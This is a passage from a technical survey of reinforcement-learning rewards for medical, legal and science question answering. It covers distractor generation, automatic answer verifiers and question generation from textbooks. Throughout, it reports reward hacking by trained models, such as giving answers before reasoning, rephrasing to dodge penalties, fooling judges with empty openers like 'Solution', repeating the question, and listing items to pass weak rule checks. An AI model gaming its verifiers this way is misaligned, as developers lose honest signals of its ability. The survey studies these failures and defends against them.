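Guo and colleagues repeated the runs with three random seeds, and IDC's averages barely changed. But the averages they list for ordinary training in that comparison, 39.33% and 48.59%, almost exactly match those of the untrained models in the table above, so the repeats don't establish how stable IDC's advantage of one to three points over ordinary training is. The advantage did reappear in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, whose average rose from 53.9% with the original questions to 55.1% with distractors it wrote itself.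 The smaller models could also write their own distractors. Llama averaged 52.5% this way, higher than with any of the stronger generators, so the method can be tried without a stronger model.

The evidence for law is thin. An appendix describes an experiment on roughly 1,000 law questions from MMLU-Pro, again with Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy was 61.7% before training, 68.3% after ordinary training and 71.1% after IDC, averaged over three runs. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the difference between the two kinds of training is about three questions.

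IDC can also produce distractors that are correct, and better scores could hide this. It treats any option the model tends to pick as a good distractor, and a model that knows some medicine will tend to pick correct options. In a check of 5,000 questions, the generator wrote an option with the same meaning as the answer for 222 (4.44%), including the pair "Vitamin B1" and "Thiamine". The equivalence check caught these, but its instructions tell it to reject an option only if the meaning is completely identical. It would pass an option that is more specific than the answer key, such as atrial fibrillation when the key is "supraventricular tachycardia", or a second drug that works equally well. Training would then punish the model for a correct answer, and nobody has counted how often that happens.

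The paper's worked example, a question about which heart murmur a doctor would hear in a man who feels dizzy five days after treatment for a heart attack, raises a different doubt. The model had always answered it correctly, so IDC tried to replace all three distractors. After two rounds of filling and two of replacement, the three distractors are word for word the original ones. Nothing in the procedure stops the generator from proposing an option that IDC has just discarded, and a single stray pick is enough for IDC to accept it again.

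### What models do with the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 models questions from 15 test collections, with and without options, to see how much the options help. A model that gets 60% right without options should get 70% with four of them if it guesses on the rest. If it actually gets 90%, the extra 20 points are what Raman and colleagues call exploitation. In general, with accuracy A_MC when the model sees k options and A_FT when it writes a free answer,

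$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Some of the gain came from working out an approximate answer and picking the nearest option, a fairly innocent use of the options, but Raman and colleagues found this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Some of the gap may also come from grading errors, since a program without a language model graded the free answers and could have missed correct ones in an unexpected form.

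Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer ability when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. A developer could do the same in training by hiding the options until the model finishes reasoning. This is harder with reasoning models, which start reasoning again as soon as the options appear.

Another remedy is to replace the correct answer with "none of the above" in some questions. Raman and colleagues tried this in choices-only tests, where the model sees the options but not the question. The change cut reasoning models' lead over other models from 12.6 points to 5.3.

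Raman and colleagues are more sceptical about harder distractors. Most models exploited MMLU-Pro's options less than those of the older MMLU, but two Mistral models exploited them more. This doesn't contradict the IDC results, because nobody had tailored MMLU-Pro's distractors to these models, and Raman and colleagues did no training. But the 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks often gives a misleading picture of its mistake. Guo and colleagues argue that good distractors work by exposing particular misconceptions, but the distractors may simply make the question harder, so that the model succeeds less often without reasoning.

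Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) defend some of this behaviour in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They ran 12 models on choices-only versions of three question collections, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 scored 0.557 on ARC, a set of mostly four-option school science questions, where random guessing would give about 0.25. Letting the models reason first raised choices-only accuracy in only 15 of the 36 model-collection pairs.

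Balepur and colleagues then read 180 choices-only reasoning traces on ARC from three of the models. In some, the model used cues unrelated to science, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to reconstruct the question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. Shallow cues were more common in failures than in successes. Balepur and colleagues say they can't rule out that the models saw some of these questions in earlier training, and a written trace isn't proof of how a model reached its answer.

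Balepur and colleagues rightly point out that a high choices-only score on a test doesn't prove that a model is ignorant or a question useless. In the case of the pregnant woman with a urinary infection, a model that rules out doxycycline and ciprofloxacin because of the pregnancy is using real pharmacology, even if it then guesses among the other four options. The formula divides reasoning into sound and flawed, and an attempt like that fits neither category.

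The argument is weaker for rewards. Reconstructing a question from its options takes skill, but real patients don't come with answer options, and a reward for that skill doesn't go to diagnosing from the findings. Somewhat reassuringly, when Balepur and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-3B in a small training run, ordinary accuracy improved more than choices-only accuracy. A developer can easily make the same comparison before and after training, and should worry if the choices-only score rises as fast as the ordinary one.

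The reward also gives a model no incentive to answer "I can't tell," which scores 0, while a guess scores 0 or 1. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly conjectures that rewarding only final answers on hard science questions teaches models to guess and verify when they would otherwise give up, but it presents no training experiment to confirm this.

### How a medical model stopped reasoning

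Zhang and colleagues, whose data included the pregnant woman's case, saw shortcuts develop during training. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, on MedQA. They compared it with another copy of the base model, trained by supervised fine-tuning to output the correct letter directly. The two did about equally well on MedQA, but the reinforcement learning model scored about 8 points higher on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro. Because the fine-tuned copy never wrote out its reasoning, this comparison can't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of reasoning before answering.

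The prompt asked for reasoning inside a marked thinking section, followed by the answer in a section of its own. Zhang and colleagues describe six stages:

1. The model ignores the format and answers briefly.
2. It follows the format but is long-winded.
3. It becomes concise and still discusses the options.
4. It states the answer at the start of the thinking section and cuts the reasoning drastically.
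5. It writes its reasoning before the thinking section begins.
6. It moves the reasoning back inside, in a shorter form, and still gives the answer away early in some cases.

One of Zhang and colleagues' sample questions, about which drug to add to aspirin for a man with chest pain, appears in both the third stage and the sixth. In the third, the model went through the wrong options one by one, although its main objection to each was that it was "not the best choice for this patient". By the sixth, it only noted that he needed antiplatelet therapy and that clopidogrel is a common antiplatelet drug before picking clopidogrel. That much reasoning may well be enough for this question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that exam questions may require less reasoning than mathematics or code. They also saw none of the checking and backtracking that researchers had reported in those fields.

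Penalizing early answers led the model to phrase them in other ways. Subtracting points for wrong answers slightly reduced accuracy and made early answers more common. Qwen2.5-7B showed similar patterns, so the problem wasn't confined to the smallest model.

### Penalties for skipping the reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, aimed two penalties at the fourth and fifth stages. Their reward for a response is

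$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

The first term is the usual score for the answer, with −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. To compute P_answer, a small language model converts the thinking section and each of a set of phrases, such as "the correct answer is", into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the thinking section is too similar to any of the phrases, the similarity score becomes the penalty. P_structural is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the thinking section.

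Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested each on 200 questions from MedQA and 200 from the health part of MMLU-Pro. The comparison models had the same preparation but not the new penalties. "Violations" are responses that break either rule.

| Model and test | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties |
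|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MedQA | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro Health | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MedQA | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU-Pro Health | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The penalties worked for Qwen, but on MMLU-Pro they lowered Llama's accuracy and increased its violations. Even the good results are hard to interpret, because the same rules count violations and impose the penalties. A model that learned to give the answer away in words unlike the listed phrases would appear to have stopped doing it. Zhang and colleagues' model avoided their penalty this way. A model could probably also avoid the penalty by padding its thinking section, since the similarity score covers the whole section and an early answer counts for less in a long text.

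Bonuses for good formatting can also cause problems. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a paper on a medical search model, reports a training run that added a small format score to every response, right or wrong. The format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. Limiting the format score to correct answers fixed this, and both then rose together. The same restriction is easy to apply to any extra reward of this kind.

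### Checking the reasoning against the answer

None of these format rules check whether the reasoning supports the answer. In *CLARity*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on case questions from China's judicial examination. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 29.3% to 58.5%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer also rose, from 7% to 31%. Even among the correct answers, nearly a quarter contradicted the reasoning before them. Typically, the reasoning accepted several options and the answer included only some of them, or the reasoning settled on one option and the answer gave another.

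Their remedy uses a second 7-billion-parameter model as a checker. It identifies which options the reasoning supports and triggers a penalty if they don't match the answer. This takes almost no legal knowledge. A short first stage of training rewards the model for discussing the options one at a time, which gives the checker reasoning to compare with the answer. Without that stage, the responses became much shorter and more superficial, so they passed the check easily. The same thing happened with a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, which caught only 40% of contradictions, compared with 94% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

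With the full method, 94.1% of the legal responses were consistent, compared with 69.3% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell from 58.5% to 56.4%, but the share of responses that were both correct and consistent rose from 45.0% to 54.4%. On MedQA, accuracy and consistency both improved.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, they shuffle the options after the model has answered, show it its reasoning again and ask for a second answer. The full bonus requires both answers to be correct, so reasoning that amounts to "the answer is C" no longer earns it. For a 7-billion-parameter model that takes video and images, the method raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on mathematics compared with GRPO.

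*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a geometry experiment in which multiple-choice training raised accuracy by 5.6 points and open-answer training raised it by 12.0. Its method cuts the model's reasoning off partway, adds slight noise to the image and has the model finish several times. The more these completions agree, the larger the reward bonus. On six image-based tests, the bonus added 7.7 points to a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, but only 0.9 points with GRPO. *CORA* (2026) instead trains a small classifier to score whether the reasoning supports the answer, which takes less compute.

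None of the four methods can detect reasoning that is consistent but wrong. A model that misreads a statute the same way every time will endorse the same option, whatever order the options are in. Lin and colleagues had people with professional legal and medical qualifications rate 50 responses for correctness on a scale of 1 to 5. In medicine, the average rating rose from 3.5 after ordinary training to 3.8 with the checker. In law, where consistency had improved by 25 points, it rose from 3.0 to 3.1.

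## Marking short answers by machine

When a question isn't multiple choice, software has to decide whether a response means the same as the answer key. If the key is "vitamin B1", a program that requires an exact match rejects "thiamine", another name for the same vitamin. This is a false negative, which withholds the reward from a correct answer. A program that instead searches the response for "vitamin B1" can produce a false positive, rewarding a wrong answer such as "vitamin B12" because it contains the same string.

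### What should count as the same answer

No verifier can be accurate until the developer has decided which differences matter. A reasonable policy for expert answers looks like this:

| Difference | Rule | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Accept established names for the same thing | "Vitamin B1" for "thiamine" | "Vitamin B12" |
| Abbreviation | Accept if only one reading fits the question | "IV NS" for "intravenous normal saline" | "MS" for "morphine sulfate" where magnesium sulfate is also plausible |
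| Units | Convert, then compare | "0.5 g" for "500 mg" | "500 µg" |
| Rounding | State the precision in the question | "6.8" for "6.79" if the question asks for one decimal place | "7" |
| Chemical name | Compare structures | "Isopropyl alcohol" for "propan-2-ol" | "Propan-1-ol" |
| Legal citation | Compare the case or provision cited | "s 9 TA 1968" for "section 9 of the Theft Act 1968" | "Section 8 of the Theft Act 1968" |
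| Broader answer | Reject | None | "Blood clot" for "pulmonary embolism" |
| Narrower answer | Accept if the question supports the extra detail | "Pneumococcal pneumonia" for "pneumonia" if the case reports that bacterium | The same answer if it does not |

Several of these rules require the verifier to see the question as well as the two answers. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a torque question with the key "6.79Nm" and the response "6.79". Its rule accepts the bare number only if the question specifies the unit and the response ends in a single number. Similarly, 1 + 3.14 is wrong for an exact calculation that gives 1 + π, but it may be fine in an engineering problem.

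Chemical names are easier to compare once software has converted them to structures, but the structures can differ in ways that matter. Metoprolol succinate and metoprolol tartrate are different salts of the same heart drug, and doctors prescribe only the first for heart failure. In law, one decision can have several citations. *Donoghue v Stevenson*, for example, appears as both [1932] AC 562 and 1932 SC (HL) 31. Citations that differ by one character can also refer to different laws, such as sections 8 and 9 of the Theft Act, which define robbery and burglary respectively. A program should therefore split a citation into its parts and look them up.

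The policy also has to cover responses that hedge. If "pulmonary embolism or pneumonia" earns the reward for "pulmonary embolism", the model being trained will learn to list diagnoses. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of whether medical image-reading models can check their own work, used a model to mark answers under similarly strict rules. The marking model accepted clear synonyms and equivalent medical phrasing, but gave no partial credit and marked yes-or-no questions strictly.

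### Comparing the text

Exact match takes almost no compute and rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. In mathematics, rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

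Scoring answers by word overlap allows partial credit. Jaccard similarity divides the number of words that two answers share by the number of distinct words across both. *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards* (Qiu, Ting and colleagues, 2025) trains models with this score and lists some of its failures. "Administer intravenous normal saline" scores 0 against the key "IV NS". "Peutz-Jeghers syndrome" scores only 0.33 because the key misspells the name as "Peutz-Jegher". By the same formula, "type 1 diabetes" scores 0.5 against "type 2 diabetes", so a wrong answer can score higher than a right one.

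Embedding similarity represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and compares the lists. It can recognize synonyms that share no words. But answers about the same topic also tend to score as similar, including opposites such as too much and too little potassium in the blood. *RARL* (2025), a method for training medical image models on limited hardware, uses a version called BERTScore as a reward between 0 and 1. Other developers set a threshold and reward every answer that scores above it.

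### Using a model to judge

A language model can instead read the question, the key and the response and decide whether they match. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o this way to mark answers to their converted exam questions, and checked 200 of its markings by hand. GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time in the stage that produced worked examples and 94.5% in reinforcement learning. Exact match, which here meant searching the response for the key, was right 70.5% and 74.5% of the time, respectively. An 8-billion-parameter verifier they trained on 20,000 markings was right more than 90% of the time.

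This was encouraging for 2024, but 200 markings are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. With an observed accuracy of 94.5%, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 97%. Overall accuracy also doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, which affect training differently.

Later medical projects adopted the same approach. *CURE-Med* (2026), on medical reasoning in many languages, also uses GPT-4o to return "True" or "False". *Med-U1* (2025) defines separate correctness rewards for multiple-choice, numerical and open-text answers.

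The measurements are more detailed in science. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a test of 2,500 answers to mark in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science, favouring answers on which five models disagreed. GPT-5 marked 84.9% of them correctly, ranging from 74.6% in physics to 90.4% in general science. On answers that the researchers had rewritten in equivalent forms, such as rearranged formulas, its accuracy fell below 50% in mathematics and physics.

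The paper's own 8-billion-parameter verifier, which reasons briefly before deciding, scored 86.3%. It beat GPT-5 in physics (79.6%) but not in chemistry, where it scored 80.6% and GPT-5 scored 88.0%. Some of its advantage probably comes from training on data from the same pipeline as the test.

*AutoVerifier* gives more recent figures, averaged over four collections of markings. Two of the collections, including Zheng and colleagues' SCI-VerifyBench, consist of deliberately difficult cases, so accuracy on routine answers should be higher.

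| Verifier | SCI-VerifyBench (%) | Average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.7 | 57.4 |
| Math-Verify, a library of mathematical rules | 60.3 | 65.8 |
| xVerify, a trained 8B model | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| CompassVerifier, a trained 32B model | 86.2 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, a general model | 86.8 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini after AutoVerifier's code rules | 89.9 | 93.1 |

In the last row, narrow rules written in code mark the cases they cover, and the model marks the rest. The rules marked 32% of the answers and agreed with the human labels on all of them. In a sample of 80 remaining errors, 53 involved ambiguous questions or doubtful labels, so a better verifier could not have fixed most of them.

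Small changes in how a developer uses a verifier can also change its accuracy, so an error rate applies only to the model and prompt it was measured with. Zheng and colleagues measured CompassVerifier-32B at 78.0% on the test for which the table lists 86.2%. When they changed the prompt, the accuracy of one 30-billion-parameter general model on another test fell from 88.7% to 75.4%.

### Using the model's own probability

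Short answers can also be marked without a verifier. After the model has written its reasoning, the software replaces the model's answer with the reference answer and calculates the probability the model assigns to it. That probability becomes the reward, so reasoning that leads towards the right answer is rewarded more.

According to Gupta and Joshi, one such method, VeriFree, is equivalent on average to exact match when there is only one correct answer. Like exact match, it therefore gives too little reward when a correct answer can be worded differently from the key. If the key is "thiamine" and a model's reasoning makes "vitamin B1" 60% likely and "thiamine" 30%, the reward is about 0.3, even though the model would answer correctly 90% of the time.

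A related method, RLPR, averages the probabilities of the individual tokens, so one surprising word lowers the score less. On general questions with human-labelled answers, it scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for a rule. It still gives correct paraphrases too little credit.

### How many rewards go to wrong answers

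Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, and the verifier accepts a share *t* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The share of rewards that go to wrong answers is

$$\frac{(1-a)f}{a\,t+(1-a)f}$$

A verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones is 95% accurate, but if the model is right only 20% of the time, about 17% of the verifier's rewards go to wrong answers. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are correct, and the verifier accepts 190 of them. It also accepts 40 of the 800 wrong answers, so 40 of its 230 rewards go to wrong answers.

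The problem is worst on hard questions. When the model is right only 5% of the time, half of the rewards go to wrong answers, compared with 5% of the rewards when it is right half the time.

A stricter verifier might accept 80% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. If 200 out of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 160 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. It is also about 95% accurate overall, but less than 5% of its rewards go to wrong answers.

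GRPO can magnify a false positive. If all 8 rollouts for a question are wrong, the question should have no effect on training, but a verifier with a 5% false positive rate accepts at least one of them 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸), assuming its errors are independent. If it accepts exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of 8.

This doesn't necessarily ruin training, because random false positives, like lucky guesses, don't favour any particular mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe theoretical work in which learning speed depends on

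$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

The model learns if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, so tolerance for reversed rewards varies by model.

The lenient verifier in the example (J = 0.90) is better by this measure than the strict one (J = 0.79). But using J to compare them assumes that the errors are random. In coding experiments, false positives did more harm than false negatives even at the same J, and they do far more harm once a model learns to cause them.

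### Why training finds the errors

A phrase that reliably fools the verifier is a shortcut like those in multiple-choice questions. Once the model happens to write the phrase, training reinforces it until it replaces real answers.

In controlled arithmetic runs by Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6% when the verifier also rewarded any response containing "python", compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because solving the problems earned more reward. An exploit is therefore most dangerous on questions that the model can rarely answer correctly, as is usual early in training on hard expert questions.

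In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped answering and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these correct, although it had been given the reference answer.

The researchers then submitted ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 12.4% and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, 6.0%. These are older models. Larger models did not reliably accept fewer empty responses, as Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6%, far fewer than Qwen2.5-72B.

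Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five judgements didn't reliably help. It lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%. Hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B cut false positives on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Hiding the question is also a poor fix for expert answers, because the units, abbreviations and level of detail required often depend on it.

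To fix the judge, Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task. They labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary markings. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on this data, accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. Its agreement with human markers remained high, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

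Most of that improvement came from ordinary verifier training. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* trained the same base model on the 160,000 markings alone, and that verifier accepted only 1.1% on average. The extra fragments made the most difference in the worst case, where that verifier had accepted 11.5%.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested the repaired judge on fixed responses and did not train another model against it. Gupta and Joshi describe a later study that included such training. The researchers searched for strings that fooled a judge and trained the judge to reject them, which prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen. Another search then found new strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

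Small medical verifiers can be fooled in similar ways. Qiu and colleagues trained a model using a 3-billion-parameter verifier that Chen and colleagues had released, and the model learned to repeat the question. In one case, the question described a dark, hairy patch on a man's chest and the answer key was "Becker's nevus". Repeating the question scored 0.98 out of 1.

Rules written in code can fail in the same way if they check too little. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles that ask for a rule explaining why some trains go east. A weak verifier checked only whether the answer put each train in the right group, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains. A stricter verifier renamed the trains before checking, which made such lists fail. They trained one copy of the same model with each verifier. The gap between the two verifiers'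 scores grew during training with the weak verifier and stayed near zero with the strict one.

### Mixing clear and noisy rewards

Developers who have both multiple-choice and open questions can train on them together, so that some rewards are exact even if others are noisy. Qiu and colleagues combined 18,600 English and Chinese multiple-choice questions with 16,000 open questions from Chen and colleagues' collection, and marked the open ones by word overlap. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

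| Model | Before training (%) | Multiple choice only (%) | Open only (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.7 | 57.2 | 40.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 | 69.8 | 68.3 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 | 71.6 | 68.8 | 71.8 |

The mixture gave the best results for all three models, though barely for Qwen3-4B. But it contained nearly twice as many questions as either part, so some of the gain may come from more data. When the amount of data was held equal, converting the multiple-choice questions to open ones made results worse. The average for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 69.8% to 66.5% when the English questions were converted and to 63.1% when all the questions were.

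Adding open questions to multiple-choice training improved open answers only slightly. On 1,000 held-out open questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.0% after multiple-choice training alone and 54.4% after mixed training, a difference of four questions. Qiu and colleagues emphasize the larger gain over training on open questions alone, after which the model scored 50.1%. Mixed training seems to have helped more because the multiple-choice questions reduced the harm from noisy rewards than because the model learned to answer openly from the open questions.

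Replacing word overlap with a trained verifier raised the open score to 60.1%, but the average answer grew from about 7 tokens to 368. GPT-4o marked this test, and Qiu and colleagues suspect it favoured long answers. Having experts mark a sample could have settled whether the answers were better. The mixture marked by word overlap also lowered the 7B model's score on 100 doctor-patient conversations, from 0.729 to 0.693, probably because word overlap rewards very short answers.

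### Combining several imperfect signals

Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *MediX-R1*, trained medical models that take images and text with a reward that adds up four checks, each worth 0 or 1:

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.513\,R_{\text{judge}} + 0.342\,R_{\text{embed}} + 0.045\,R_{\text{modality}}$$

R_judge is Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no decision on whether the answer matches the key. R_embed is 1 if a medical embedding model gives the two a similarity of at least 0.8. R_format checks the layout of the response, and R_modality checks whether the model correctly names the type of image, such as an X-ray. Format gets 10% of the weight, image type gets 5% of the remainder, and judge and embedding split the rest 60:40.

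Both main checks had failed when used alone. The embedding model gave full marks to a hyphen when the correct answer was "Renal artery", and the judge accepted a sentence with an unfilled placeholder in place of the correct answer, "Lung". Mullappilly and colleagues therefore stripped punctuation before computing embeddings and gave no embedding reward for very short answers or those made mostly of symbols.

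They compared the rewards on Qwen2.5-VL, using versions of the models saved before any reward hacking set in. Every reward included the format check.

| Reward | Text tests | Image tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.675 | 0.376 | 0.570 |
| String matching | 0.660 | 0.382 | 0.562 |
| Embedding only | 0.640 | 0.409 | 0.558 |
| Judge only | 0.666 | 0.400 | 0.572 |
| Judge and embedding | 0.686 | 0.410 | 0.589 |
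| All four checks | 0.687 | 0.431 | 0.597 |

No reward with a single correctness check improved text scores over no training. The combined reward improved them by only about one point, and most of its overall gain came from questions with images. It also raised the score of a larger model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, from 0.698 to 0.736. The model that marked these tests was from the same family as the reward judge, but replacing it with GPT-5.1 changed the scores by no more than 0.005.

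Because the checks are added together, a wrong answer that is close to the key in meaning, such as the wrong artery, could fail the judge and still score 0.487 by passing everything else. A correct answer in unusual words that fails the embedding check scores 0.658, so training would still favour the correct answer, but by a small margin.

### Auditing a verifier

An audit should use answers from the model that is about to be trained, since a verifier that does well on another model's answers may fail on these. Experts mark a sample without seeing the verifier's decisions, as the annotator did for 100 answers in *Verification Mirage*. The developer then calculates separate false positive and false negative rates for each subject and type of answer. Precise estimates need more marked answers than most published audits contain. If a verifier accepts 20 of 400 wrong answers, its actual false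 positive rate is probably between 3% and 8%.

Random samples rarely contain the responses that a model will later discover, so the developer also needs to try some deliberately:

- a blank response, a punctuation mark, and an opener such as "Solution";
- the question repeated, or a template with the answer left blank;
- several answers at once, including the correct one;
- the opposite of the key, a broader term, and the right number with the wrong unit;
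- correct answers in unusual wording, to find false negatives.

A few lines of code can reject empty and repeated responses and accept obvious matches, leaving a model to judge the rest. Gupta and Joshi describe a version of this in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model checks only the answers that a rule has rejected. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points to the trained model's accuracy and only 6% to the time per training step. They did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepted, so an audit would need to measure that.

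The audit has to continue during training because the model's answers change. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a verifier with no reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Verifiers that can see the reference answer may catch more of a strong model's errors, but few researchers have measured this. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

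Experts or a stricter verifier should regularly mark a fresh sample of answers, with extra weight on those that earned the reward. If the training reward keeps rising while the independent score does not, the model is probably exploiting an error in the verifier. A sudden drop in response length and the same phrase appearing in answers to unrelated questions are warning signs that are easier to check, so the developer can watch for both at every step. The independent score must stay out of the reward, or the model will start learning to exploit errors in the independent marking too.

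## Generating questions from textbooks and papers

Chen and colleagues could use only about a fifth of the exam questions they collected. Textbooks, websites and journals hold far more material, so developers use language models to turn it into questions.

### From a passage to a finished question

Suppose a paper on salty soils contains this passage, invented for illustration:

> We grew barley seedlings for 14 days at 22 °C in nutrient solution, with or without 150 mM sodium chloride. Mean shoot dry mass was 0.60 g without salt and 0.36 g with it. Adding 5 mM calcium chloride to the salt solution raised the mean to 0.51 g. Calcium may protect seedlings by limiting how much sodium enters the roots, but we did not measure sodium in the tissue.

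A typical pipeline has six steps:

1. The developer chooses the paper, after checking that its licence allows this use.
2. A model drafts a question and answer from the passage. The question is "How much of the lost growth did calcium restore?" and the answer is "Calcium raised mean shoot mass from 0.36 g to 0.51 g, restoring 0.15 g of the 0.24 g lost."
3. The model makes the question self-contained by adding the plant, the salt and the three measurements.
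4. It shortens the answer to "62.5%" and changes the question to ask for a percentage to one decimal place, so that the verifier can handle rounding.
5. A second model checks the measurements against the passage and repeats the calculation: (0.51 − 0.36) / (0.60 − 0.36) = 0.625.
6. Software compares the question with the rest of the collection and deletes near-copies.

The finished question is: "Barley seedlings grown in a nutrient solution reached a mean shoot dry mass of 0.60 g. With 150 mM sodium chloride added, they reached 0.36 g, and with 5 mM calcium chloride added as well, they reached 0.51 g. What percentage of the mass lost to sodium chloride did the calcium chloride restore? Answer to one decimal place."

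The question takes a little thought, because dividing the wrong pair of numbers gives 85.0% or 41.7%. But it leaves out why calcium helps, which is what the researchers most wanted to know.

### 12,800 textbooks

The best-documented pipeline of this kind produced TextbookReasoning, a set of about 652,000 university-level questions. For *MegaScience*, Fan, Wang and Liu (2025) downloaded books from the web, dropped those whose records marked them as restricted, and had Llama-3.3-70B sort the rest by subject and level. This left 12,800 books in medicine and biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics, computer science and economics, but none in law.

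Fan and colleagues cut the books into chunks of 4,096 tokens and ran two prompts on each. The strict prompt accepted only questions that need several steps of reasoning and come with a full solution. The looser one accepted any complete question and answer, and could also turn a statement, such as the description of a biological mechanism, into a question. They preferred extracting questions to inventing them because extraction keeps more of what the book's author wrote.

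| Stage | All subjects | Mathematics | Medicine | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted pairs | 945,683 | 560,162 | 125,215 | 72,735 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 767,893 | 472,740 | 111,930 | 39,984 |
| After rewriting and removing faulty pairs | 728,767 | 444,126 | 109,192 | 37,890 |
| After removing likely test questions | 651,840 | 424,714 | 81,638 | 32,157 |

Mathematics supplied 65% of the final questions from 12% of the books, while computer science supplied under 3% of the questions from 47% of the books. More than 60% of the mathematics chunks contained a usable question, compared with roughly 10% or less in the other subjects. A pipeline that extracts exercises therefore favours subjects whose textbooks print exercises with answers.

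The duplicate filter compared the words in each pair of questions and removed questions with a similarity above 0.6. It deleted 45% of the chemistry questions. Some of these were probably copies the pipeline had made, since both prompts could extract the same exercise. Word overlap is also a crude way to detect duplicate expert questions. If two questions share a long case history but one asks for the diagnosis and the other for the treatment, the filter might delete one. But it would keep two differently worded questions that test the same fact.

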